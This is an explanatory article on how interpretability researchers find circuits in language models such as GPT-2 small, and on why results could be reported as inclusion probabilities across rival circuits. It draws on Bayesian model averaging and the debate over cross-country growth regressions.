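# Reporting interpretability results as distributions over explanations rather than single circuits

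## Circuits, rival explanations and model averaging

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by examining and changing the numbers inside it. Much of this work on language models proposes a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that the researchers say produces a given behaviour, such as completing a date sensibly. Researchers usually publish one circuit per behaviour, but many different circuits often pass the same tests. Some researchers now propose reporting how strongly the evidence supports each connection across all the plausible circuits. Economists had the same problem with rival regressions, most famously over what makes countries' economies grow, and many turned to a technique called model averaging.

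### How researchers find a circuit

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that total, so an earlier component can directly influence any later one. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an *edge* wherever one component passes information to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491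 edges in it, treating the three inputs of each head separately.

The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a number that measures it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with 18 or higher. The measure is the probability of an ending above 17 minus the probability of one at 17 or below. The analyst also needs corrupted prompts, which keep the sentence but remove the information that matters. In this example, the starting year can be changed to one ending in 01, which gives the model no reason to avoid any particular ending.

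*Patching* then replaces the signal inside the model on one prompt with the signal from another. It takes three runs, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, set out: a clean run, a corrupted run, and a run in which the analyst swaps one component's signal between them and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Putting a corrupted signal into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that component. Putting a clean signal into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. (*Ablation* is the broader word for removing a component's signal; some researchers set it to zero or to its average instead.)

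The same operation works on a single edge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the score of an edge $e$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$s_e(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[e \leftarrow \tilde h_e]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is the measure of performance and $\tilde h_e$ is the replacement signal on that edge. A large score means that performance falls a long way when the edge carries the wrong information.

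Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries deleting each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's signal with the corrupted version, while the edges it has already deleted stay corrupted. It then measures how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the deletion increases that distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the date task, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

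Testing edges one by one is slow. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching, approximates all the scores at once:

$$s_e(x) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\cdot\left(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

The first factor is the gradient, the rate at which performance changes with the signal on the edge, and the second is the size of the change that patching would make to that signal. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every edge in the model, whereas ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests. The scores are less accurate, however, because the formula assumes that performance changes linearly near the clean prompt, and they can miss effects that arise only when several edges change together. The analyst averages each edge's scores over the prompts and, in the simplest version, keeps the edges with the largest averages.

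The analyst still needs to test the resulting subgraph for *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. One common measure is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. A stricter test also ablates the circuit, leaves the rest intact, and checks whether the behaviour breaks down. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. They attribute this partly to redundant pathways outside the circuit that can produce the same behaviour.

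Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recast the whole procedure as a problem of estimation. Each edge has a true average score $\mu_e$ over all the prompts that could elicit the behaviour. Nobody can run all of them, so the analyst computes an average $\hat s_e$ from a sample, and a selection rule $\mathcal{A}$ with settings $\Lambda$ (the cut-off, for instance) turns the averages into a circuit:

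$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat s_e\}, \Lambda\big)$$

$C$ is a point estimate, a single best guess without a margin of error. The selection rule discards further information by turning each edge's continuous score into a yes or a no. If the cut-off is 0.010, an edge that scores 0.011 goes into the circuit and one that scores 0.009 stays out. Another batch of prompts might well swap them, but the published diagram does not mark either as borderline. The circuit can also depend on the settings. Conmy and colleagues found their methods very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case even the order in which ACDC visited the edges affected the result.

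### Rival explanations

To compare two circuits, researchers mostly use the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no edge in common score 0. Two circuits of ten edges that share five score 5/15, or about 0.33. One limitation of the measure is that a circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of 1,000 scores only 0.01. Another is that a disagreement over a trivial edge counts as much as a disagreement over a central one.

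When two faithful circuits overlap very little, tests may not show which one is right. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. The model $y = (\alpha + \beta)x$ is not identifiable, because data can determine only the sum of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the pair (1, 2) fits exactly as well as (2, 1). Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. *Non-identifiability* means that several explanations fit all possible evidence of a given kind equally well.

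Two different explanations of a behaviour can both be true, for example when one describes single neurons and the other describes whole layers. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They found such pairs even in a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was trained to compute XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had several valid interpretations of which logic gates its neurons implement. More than one algorithm also passed stricter tests, which intervene on the network's internal states and compare the effects with those the algorithm predicts.

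### Model averaging

An economist who wants to know whether primary schooling raises growth has to decide which other variables to include in the equation, and $k$ optional variables allow $2^k$ equations. Standard practice was to choose one and proceed as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in the widely used tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, warned that this produces over-confident inferences and decisions riskier than people think. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes an extreme case in which Durlauf and colleagues examined the effect of capital punishment on murder with 20 regressions that differed in four modelling choices. The estimates of net lives saved per execution ran from −63.6 to 20.9, a range that readers could not have seen from any one regression.

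*Model averaging* keeps every candidate and gives each a weight. Let $M_1, \dots, M_K$ be the *candidate set*, the regressions or circuits under consideration, and let $y$ be the data. Before looking at the data the analyst gives each candidate a *prior* weight $P(M_j)$. Bayes' theorem then supplies the weight after the data are in:

$$P(M_j \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}$$

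The term $p(y \mid M_j)$, the marginal likelihood, is the probability that candidate $j$ assigned to the data that actually occurred, averaged over the values its parameters might take. For any quantity of interest $\Delta$, say next year's growth rate, the conclusion is a mixture of what the candidates imply:

$$P(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\Delta \mid y, M_j)\,P(M_j \mid y)$$

If the candidates disagree about $\Delta$, the mixture is wide, and the stated uncertainty grows accordingly. The *posterior inclusion probability* of a variable or an edge $e$ is the total weight of the candidates that contain it:

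$$P(e \mid y) = \sum_{j\,:\,e \in M_j} P(M_j \mid y)$$

Steel grants that choosing a single model may be the right strategy for someone who wants to identify the true model and knows it is among the candidates. He sees no reason to rely on one model for questions that are not about a particular model. Whether a given edge takes part in a behaviour looks like such a question. In a published comment on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, however, David Draper judged the predictive advantage of averaging "not large in practical terms" in one of their medical examples. He also suggested that the penalty for searching through models should be small when observations far outnumber variables. In circuit discovery, by contrast, there are usually many more edges than prompts.

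The formula for the weights has a consequence that matters a good deal for circuits. Dividing the weight of one candidate by that of another gives

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid y)}{P(M_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

If two candidates assign the same probability to every possible set of data, the middle fraction is always 1, and the ratio of their weights never changes from the one the analyst chose at the start. Averaging therefore keeps both candidates in view but does not solve non-identifiability, because the split between them comes entirely from the prior. Economists had trouble choosing a prior even where the data could distinguish between candidates. Averaging also gives zero weight to any candidate that nobody thought to list, however good it is.

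Steel also requires $\Delta$ to have "a common interpretation across models", and Fragoso and Louzada (2015) likewise write of a quantity "present in all models". A forecast easily meets this condition, but a regression coefficient may not. Draper objected in another part of his comment that the coefficient of $x_1$ in a regression on $x_1$ alone is "a different beast" from its coefficient once $x_2$ is in the equation. *An even more compact defense of coefficient model averaging* (2018) quotes the objection and discusses an example about blood pressure. With only the treatment in the equation, its coefficient compares treated with untreated people regardless of age. With age added, it compares people of the same age. If older people receive the treatment more often, the two coefficients measure different things, and it is hard to say what their average measures. Banner and Higgs (2017),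 in *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients*, raise the same concern about averaging coefficients, which has become common practice. The usual defence is that an analyst who wants the causal effect of the treatment is estimating the same quantity with both equations, and the equation without age estimates it badly.

Circuits can break the condition in ways that are easy to overlook. Saying that an edge belongs to the circuit means the same thing in every candidate only if all the candidates are parts of the same graph, concern the same behaviour and rest on the same kind of corruption. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise, and they point out that varying the strength of the noise changes the experimental question from which components transmit small disturbances to which transmit large ones. Some newer methods first build a more readable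 stand-in for the model and draw edges between its features. An edge there is a direct influence between two features on one prompt. This differs from an edge between two attention heads, so pooling the two kinds would repeat the mistake in the blood-pressure example.

### An example with three edges

Suppose that a network has three edges of interest, a, b and c, and that an analyst considers five candidate circuits. Each circuit has a prior weight of 0.20, and the marginal likelihoods are in the ratio 8 : 7 : 3 : 1 : 1. The posterior weights follow from the formula.

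| Candidate circuit | Weight | Contains a | Contains b | Contains c | Contains a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 0.40 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {b, c} | 0.35 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| {a, b, c} | 0.15 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {c} | 0.05 | no | no | yes | no |
| {a, b} | 0.05 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Total weight of the candidates marked "yes" | | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The best circuit, {a, c}, has a weight of only 0.40. If an analyst publishes only that circuit, readers will conclude that b plays no part, although b has an inclusion probability of 0.55. It is much safer to claim that the circuit contains c, or that it contains at least one of a and b. The latter claim has a probability of 0.95, even though neither a nor b is well supported on its own.

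The separate figures for a and b do not show this last fact. If the two edges appeared independently, they would appear together with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, but the actual probability is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Economists call such dependence *jointness*. Edges that tend to appear in place of each other, as a and b do, are substitutes, while edges that tend to appear together are complements. Overlap scores don't show this relationship either, because the two leading candidates have a Jaccard overlap of one third, which makes them look mostly unrelated.

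It is also unsafe to assemble a circuit from the inclusion probabilities. One well-known rule keeps every component with an inclusion probability of at least 0.5, and Steel reports conditions under which this rule gives the best single regression model for prediction. Here it would select {a, b, c}, a circuit with a weight of 0.15.

Real circuit studies seldom have a likelihood to put into the formula, since a faithfulness score is not the probability of any data. Researchers can instead repeat the analysis and record each edge's *inclusion frequency*, the share of runs that select it. If 100 runs produced the five circuits above 40, 35, 15, 5 and 5 times, the arithmetic would be identical, but the 0.60 for edge a would describe the search procedure and only indirectly the model. Méloux and colleagues regard the circuits they obtained from resampled prompts as a first approximation to a posterior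 distribution over graphs, and leave a properly Bayesian version to future work. Barez and colleagues make the more modest request that researchers run the method with several random seeds, settings and paraphrases, and report both the *robust* findings, which survive such changes, and the *fragile* ones, which do not.

### Where the spread comes from

Circuits may differ because data are limited, because the analyst made different choices, or because several working circuits coexist in the model. The same inclusion frequency means something different in each case.

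Limited data is the familiar source of uncertainty. Scores vary from prompt to prompt, so a sample gives a noisy average, and edges near the cut-off appear in the circuit for some samples but not others. Quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves the noise. In this case, a weight of 0.40 is an ordinary degree of confidence and should move towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates.

Adding more prompts will not remove the variation that comes from the analyst's choices. Mahale varied seven settings of circuit discovery for a single task on GPT-2 small, including the scoring method, the kind of ablation and the evaluation metric, and took every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 yielded a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. Some of this low overlap is due to differences in circuit size. The circuits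 ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges cannot overlap one of 10,000 by more than 0.1 per cent.

Mahale translated each circuit into a standard statement about how large it is and whether it lies in the early, middle or late layers, and found that two combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 73.1 per cent when the random seed, which determined only the sample of prompts, was held fixed, and 59.4 per cent when the evaluation metric was held fixed. At least for this model and task, the choice of prompts hardly mattered compared with the analyst's other decisions.

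Averages over such choices depend on which choices are included. Mahale gave four metrics equal shares of the design, but a threshold rule discarded more circuits for some metrics than for others, and one metric supplied 52 per cent of those that remained. An inclusion frequency computed from the remaining circuits therefore partly reflects the threshold rule.

The model may also contain more than one working circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. The number of possible subsets of edges grows so fast with network size that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same output, and a small difference in output does not change the model's decision if the decision has enough margin. The proof assumes that the network is approximately linear in the relevant region. Researchers have since reported coexisting circuits in GPT-2. A model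 may also use different mechanisms for different prompts within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging the scores over all the prompts can then blend these mechanisms into a single circuit.

When circuits coexist, the 0.40 for {a, c} is not the probability that {a, c} is the true circuit, because {b, c} may be just as real. Stable results do not prove that a circuit is unique, because a fixed procedure run on many prompts may return the same one of several working circuits every time. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because some of the instability may be noise that better methods could remove.

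A further experiment can sometimes distinguish these cases. In the three-edge example, the 0.95 for "a or b" might mean that the model relies on one of the two edges and the analyst does not yet know which, or that either edge is enough. The analyst can patch a alone in the full network, then b alone, then both together. If the model relies on a, patching a will damage the behaviour and patching b will not. If either edge is enough, patching one alone will do little, but patching both will break the behaviour.

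## Growth regressions and the search for robust variables

Economists who study growth cannot run an experiment of that kind, because they cannot rerun a country's history without its schools, so they compare countries instead. The usual method, which spread after an influential 1991 paper by Robert Barro, is to regress countries' average growth rates over several decades on a handful of their characteristics. The coefficient on primary schooling then estimates how much faster countries with more schooling grew than countries with less, holding the other variables in the equation fixed.

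Results depend heavily on what else the equation includes, and theory gives little help in choosing. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, collected about 60 variables that earlier researchers had found significant in at least one regression. Almost every growth theory gives a role to the "level of technology", and a good theorist can argue that nearly anything affects it, including taxes, the weather and attitudes to work. Researchers also have to choose their measures, so someone who believes that efficient government matters must decide whether to measure corruption or bad bureaucracy.

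Growth regressions also have few countries to draw on. *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging* (Ley and Steel, 2009) compared three growth data sets, which had 41 to 67 candidate variables and only 72 to 93 observations. A regression that includes every candidate variable estimates each coefficient very poorly, or not at all if the variables outnumber the countries. So researchers tried different combinations, and they kept finding that a variable was significant alongside two others but not when they added a third.

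### Leamer's complaint

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, objected to this way of working before the growth literature took it up. He described colleagues who fit many models, perhaps thousands, and publish the one or few that please them. Textbook standard errors and significance tests assume that the analyst chose the equation before looking at the data, so they lose their meaning after such a search. Leamer thought the profession knew this, writing that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analyses seriously".

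Disclosing the full search does not obviously solve the problem. In *S-values*, a later lecture, Leamer (2015) imagined two economists who report the same equation. One tried only that equation, while the second found it after 1,000 trials and also reported the other 999. It is hard to see how one result could be more reliable than the other, since the data and the estimate are identical. The 999 extra regressions show how much the estimate depends on the choice of equation, but it depends on that choice just as much for the economist who ran only one.

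Leamer separated the sampling uncertainty in an estimate, which shrinks as data accumulate, from misspecification uncertainty, which does not. The 1983 paper illustrates the difference with a roomful of volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers and get 1.325 millimetres on average, with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but by that point the rulers are the main source of error, so it would be better to find a micrometer. The data contain no information about how large the misspecification is, so the analyst has to judge that separately.

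Leamer's remedy was to report how the conclusion changes as the assumptions change. Economists already published tables showing a coefficient with and without a few extra variables, but these tables cover a tiny part of the possible assumptions. Leamer wanted to know whether all the assumptions in a whole region lead to much the same conclusion or some lead to a radically different one. A conclusion that minor changes in assumptions can reverse is fragile, and people should not believe it. Leamer called the opposite "sturdy".

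### Extreme bounds analysis

*Extreme bounds analysis* is the technique for making such statements. The analyst picks one coefficient of interest and sorts the other variables into core variables, which stay in every equation, and doubtful ones, which a reasonable person might leave out. The analyst then estimates the equation with every permitted combination of doubtful variables and records the coefficient's smallest and largest values. If these have opposite signs, the finding is fragile.

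Leamer's example was the effect of the death penalty on murder, which Durlauf and colleagues later revisited. He used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression with all the variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. But people disagree about what causes murder, and so about which variables are doubtful. Leamer set out five outlooks and found the bounds on the estimate under each.

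| Outlook | Core variables | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 to 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 to 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 to 4.10 |

Only someone with one of the first two of the five outlooks can conclude that executions deter murder regardless of how they treat the variables they doubt. Leamer therefore judged the inference too fragile to believe.

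Two replies criticized the method itself. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* showed that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for dropping the doubtful variables, a standard test of whether those variables jointly improve the fit. On this view the bounds add nothing to older tests, and the choice of which variables to doubt is as arbitrary as the selective reporting that Leamer wanted to replace. *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* applied the bounds to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education, and these failed too. This objection is fair, because if a test also undermines results that economists have other good reasons to accept, failing it is weak evidence against any particular result. The first objection is also true, since the verdict in the table depends on the row. But the table at least lets readers see the choice of doubtful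 variables, which they can't see from a single published regression.

To make the choice less personal, Leamer (2016), in *S-values*, replaces the sorting into core and doubtful variables with a conventional range of prior beliefs. Each prior is centred on zero, and its width reflects how much of the variation in the outcome the analyst expects the variables to explain. Three ranges of that expectation produce three ranges of estimates for each coefficient. The *s-value* is the midpoint of a range of estimates divided by half its width. If it is greater than 1 or less than −1, the whole range lies on one side of zero and the sign is sturdy. The s-value summarises ambiguity about the model in roughly the way a t-statistic summarises sampling noise.

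### Almost nothing survives

Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions*, brought extreme bounds to the growth literature. Their equations had the form

$$\gamma = \alpha_j + \beta_{yj}\,y + \beta_{zj}\,z + \beta_{xj}\,x_j + \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the growth rate, $z$ is the variable under test, $y$ is a fixed core and $x_j$ is one selection of up to three variables from the doubtful pool. The core contained initial income, the investment rate, secondary-school enrolment and population growth. Each selection $j$ gives an estimate $\hat\beta_{zj}$ with a standard error $\hat\sigma_{zj}$, and the bounds are

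$$\text{lower} = \min_j\big(\hat\beta_{zj} - 2\hat\sigma_{zj}\big), \qquad \text{upper} = \max_j\big(\hat\beta_{zj} + 2\hat\sigma_{zj}\big)$$

This version is harsher than Leamer's in one respect, because the two standard errors let a regression break the result merely by being imprecise.

Almost every finding in the literature turned out to be fragile. The main exception was that countries investing a larger share of national income grew faster, whatever other variables the regression included. Levine and Renelt thought that policy in general was related to growth, but almost no single policy indicator had a strong relationship with it. They also found that replacing exports with imports or total trade gave almost the same results, so researchers could not use a regression that seemed to show the benefits of exporting to distinguish them from the benefits of trade in general.

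Even this verdict depended on the assumption that the relationships were linear. When *A non-linear sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions (2000)* allowed some of them to be non-linear, several distortions, such as volatile domestic credit and misaligned exchange rates, had a robust negative effect on growth.

Sala-i-Martin's more basic objection was that a single estimate with the wrong sign is enough to fail a variable. If the estimates of a coefficient scatter widely enough for a few to have the wrong sign, anyone who runs enough regressions will eventually find one. Adding regressions can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so a longer list of doubtful variables makes failure more likely whatever the variable's true effect. Many of the growth variables also measure similar things, which makes individual coefficients less stable.

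Sala-i-Martin assembled 62 variables besides the investment rate. Three of them (income, life expectancy and primary-school enrolment, all in 1960) appeared in every regression. He tested each of the other 59 with every possible trio of the remaining 58, which made 30,856 regressions per variable and nearly two million in all. The published version is therefore titled "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions". The longer version repeated the exercise with investment among the fixed variables. He used only trios partly because his computer ran 2,000 regressions a minute and would have needed about four years for the 3.9 billion regressions with no fixed variables.

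All but one of the 59 variables failed the extreme bounds test. The exception was the share of a country's population that is Confucian, which is zero almost everywhere outside the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Initial income failed although it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions. Investment, the main variable to pass in Levine and Renelt's study, failed although it was significant in 97 per cent of its regressions. A country's land area, which was significant in about one regression in 5,000, also failed.

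### From bounds to a distribution

Sala-i-Martin replaced the pass-or-fail test with a degree of confidence, based on the whole distribution of a coefficient. For each regression $j$, let $\Phi_{zj}(0)$ be the share of the estimated distribution of $\beta_z$ that lies on one side of zero. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\Phi_z(0) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_{zj}\,\Phi_{zj}(0), \qquad \omega_{zj} = \frac{L_{zj}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{zi}}$$

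Here $L_{zj}$ is the likelihood of regression $j$, so equations that fit well get more weight. Sala-i-Martin always reports the larger side, so the figure runs from 0.5, where the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, to 1. Of the 59 variables, 21 scored above 0.95, including equipment investment, the rule of law and years of openness to trade. Government spending, inflation and the size of the financial sector scored lower.

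The weights can mislead, though, because an equation may fit well for a bad reason, such as including a variable that growth itself influences. Sala-i-Martin warned that one or two such equations could receive nearly all the weight. The number of revolutions and coups may be an example. It was significant in under 3 per cent of its regressions, yet scored 0.995 with weights and only 0.696 without them, so its high score clearly depends on a few well-fitting equations. Three other variables also fell below 0.95 without weights, but most of the list was the same either way, which is somewhat reassuring.

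The method also had two restrictions that a proper average would not need. Every equation included the same three variables, so their importance was assumed in the main results (Sala-i-Martin tested them separately). All the equations also had to be the same size, because the likelihood does not penalize extra variables and larger equations would have outweighed smaller ones.

### Trillions of regressions

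The two studies that followed dropped both restrictions and averaged over regressions of every size. Fernandez, Ley and Steel (2001), in *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions*, used 41 variables and 72 countries. With 41 variables there are $2^{41}$ possible regressions, about 2.2 trillion. That is too many to run, so the researchers used an algorithm that samples regressions with more weight more often. The weight was spread very thinly over many regressions, and averaging predicted growth in countries left out of the estimation better than a single chosen regression did.

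They agreed with Sala-i-Martin, against Levine and Renelt, that some variables clearly help to explain growth. But in *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, an earlier version of the work, Steel and Ley (1999) reported that the variables they found most useful differed substantially from Sala-i-Martin's, which makes the broader agreement less valuable.

Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, went up to 67 variables for 88 countries. That makes $2^{67}$ candidate regressions, or about 150 billion billion, from which they drew roughly 89 million at random. They gave regression $j$ a weight proportional to

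$$P(M_j)\; T^{-k_j/2}\; SSE_j^{-T/2}$$

where $T$ is the number of countries, $k_j$ is the number of variables in the regression and $SSE_j$ is the sum of its squared errors. The middle factor is the penalty on size that the 1997 method lacked. With 88 countries, one more variable divides the weight by about 9.4, so it has to reduce the squared errors by about 5 per cent to earn its place. The prior raises the bar. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues assumed that a good growth equation has about seven variables, which gives each variable a prior inclusion probability of 7/67, or 0.104, and pushes the required reduction to between 9 and 10 per cent.

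They counted a variable as robust if the data raised its inclusion probability above that starting value. Eighteen variables qualified, and they judged three more to be marginal. This standard is generous, and calling all 18 "robust" suggests stronger evidence than it requires. Only five had an inclusion probability above one half: a dummy variable for East Asian countries (1 for those countries and 0 for the rest), primary schooling, the price of investment goods, initial income and the share of land in the tropics. At the bottom of the list, the index of linguistic and ethnic division reached 0.105 and government consumption 0.104, both almost the same as the starting value.

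### Why the same data look hopeless and informative

None of the 18 variables would have passed an extreme bounds test, because for every variable Sala-i-Martin and colleagues could find many regressions in which it was insignificant. The table lists each variable's inclusion probability and the share of regressions in which it was significant. The last column gives the change in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the variable. This is the variable's standard deviation multiplied by Sala-i-Martin and colleagues' average coefficient for equations that include the variable.

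| Variable | Significant in | Inclusion probability | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schooling, 1960 | 96% | 0.796 | +0.79 |
| Price of investment goods | 99% | 0.774 | −0.45 |
| Initial income | 30% | 0.685 | −0.77 |
| Confucian share of population | 97% | 0.206 | +0.43 |
| Mining share of the economy | 7% | 0.124 | +0.30 |
| Years open to trade | 98% | 0.119 | +0.42 |
| Exchange-rate distortions | 92% | 0.082 | −0.33 |

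Initial income is the clearest case. It was insignificant in 70 per cent of the regressions, and any one of those would be enough to reject it under extreme bounds. As Sala-i-Martin and colleagues put it, each regression there "carries a veto", however badly it fits. In the average, those regressions got little weight because they fitted the data very poorly. With 88 countries, a regression whose squared errors are 10 per cent larger than those of a rival of the same size gets about one sixty-sixth of the rival's weight. The regressions that include income hold just over two thirds of the total weight, and across them its coefficient is almost certainly negative.

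Openness to trade, by contrast, was significant in 98 per cent of regressions but had an inclusion probability of only 0.119. A regression drawn at random usually lacks the best predictors, and openness can stand in for some of them. Once they are included, openness adds much less. Counting how often each variable is significant would therefore have overstated the importance of openness and understated that of the other variable.

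Extreme bounds analysis tests whether any equation on the list leads to a different conclusion, and with dozens of variables one nearly always does. Averaging measures how much of the support lies with such equations. Averaging seems more useful to someone who has to act on the answer, but it takes a stronger assumption, that fit is a good guide to which equation is right. It can also be sensitive to outliers, because the weights fall steeply as the squared errors rise, and a single unusual country can shift those errors by several per cent. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues noted that Botswana, which discovered diamonds in the 1960s and then grew extraordinarily fast, was an outlier in the regressions that included mining. Sturm and de Haan (2005) found that a different treatment of outliers changed the list of significant variables in Sala-i-Martin's earlier data.

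### The case against choosing one regression

Some economists thought this exercise unnecessary. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, argued that an analyst need only start with an equation containing every variable and reduce it step by step to a smaller one that still passes the statistical tests. They did this with their software within 15 minutes of receiving the data set that Fernandez and colleagues had used. That data set had 41 variables for 72 countries, so the full equation was at least a feasible starting point. It is a poor one with 67 variables and 88 countries. When Sala-i-Martin and colleagues put all the variables into a single regression, only the price of investment goods was significant even at the 10 per cent level, and several of the leading variables had the opposite sign from the one averaging supported.

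Even when the reduction goes well, it ends with one equation, and Steel objects that selecting a single model typically understates the uncertainty. The variance of an averaged coefficient shows what goes missing:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta \mid y) = \sum_j P(M_j \mid y)\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta \mid y, M_j) \;+\; \sum_j P(M_j \mid y)\,\big(\hat\beta_j - E(\beta \mid y)\big)^2$$

The first sum is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the regressions. The second measures how much their estimates disagree. For example, if two equally weighted regressions have estimates of 1 and 3, each with a standard error of 0.5, then publishing only one of them means reporting a standard error of 0.5, while averaging them gives an estimate of 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

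The second sum measures how much the candidates differ from each other, which is only part of Leamer's misspecification uncertainty. If all the candidates share a fault, such as omitting the same cause, they can differ very little and still all be wrong.

Steel's main example from growth economics is a dispute over whether institutions, trade or geography drives development. Frankel and Romer concluded in 1999 that trade was the dominant driver. Acemoglu and colleagues in 2001 and Rodrik and colleagues in 2004 concluded that the only robust driver was the quality of institutions, such as secure property rights. In Steel's account, each of these influential papers used a small number of equations built around a favoured theory and did not adequately allow for the alternatives. Eicher and Newiak in 2013 and Lenkoski and colleagues in 2014 averaged over wider sets of equations and found that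 all three theories mattered.

This is probably the best case for averaging in the growth literature, since confident papers had contradicted each other largely because of what each had left out. But an average can still be wrong. Countries with good institutions tend to trade more, and when the data cannot separate two causes, an average will split the credit between them even if only one has an effect.

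### What an inclusion probability leaves open

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues describe a variable's inclusion probability as a measure of how well the regressions that contain it fit the data, compared with those that don't, after penalizing regressions with more variables. This measure leaves out several things that readers might want to know.

A variable's inclusion probability does not measure the size of its effect. In the table above, the price of investment goods and the Confucian share of the population go with almost the same change in growth, 0.45 and 0.43 points, but their inclusion probabilities are 0.774 and 0.206. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues therefore report the coefficient separately, in two versions. Among equations that include primary schooling, a rise of ten percentage points in enrolment goes with 0.27 points of extra annual growth. A forecaster who is unsure whether schooling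 belongs in the equation would multiply this by schooling's inclusion probability, 0.796, and use 0.21. The sign of the effect also needs its own figure, because a variable could in principle improve the fit in most equations while its sign remained in doubt.

A high inclusion probability also does not show that a variable causes growth. The highest, 0.823, belonged to the dummy variable for East Asia, which is not something a government can change. It shows that East Asian countries grew faster than their other measured characteristics would predict, but not why. Reverse causation is also possible. Sala-i-Martin preferred variables from around 1960 and left out measures of corruption from 1985, because corruption by then might have been a result of slow growth. Early measurement makes reverse causation less likely, but it does not rule out a third factor that affects both schooling and growth.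 The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview* recounts the later view of Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke that Leamer had identified the problem correctly but not necessarily the solution. They put more faith in better research designs than in more sensitivity analysis. Leamer's remark about the micrometer makes a similar point. Circuit researchers have an advantage here, because they can patch an edge and observe the effect directly.

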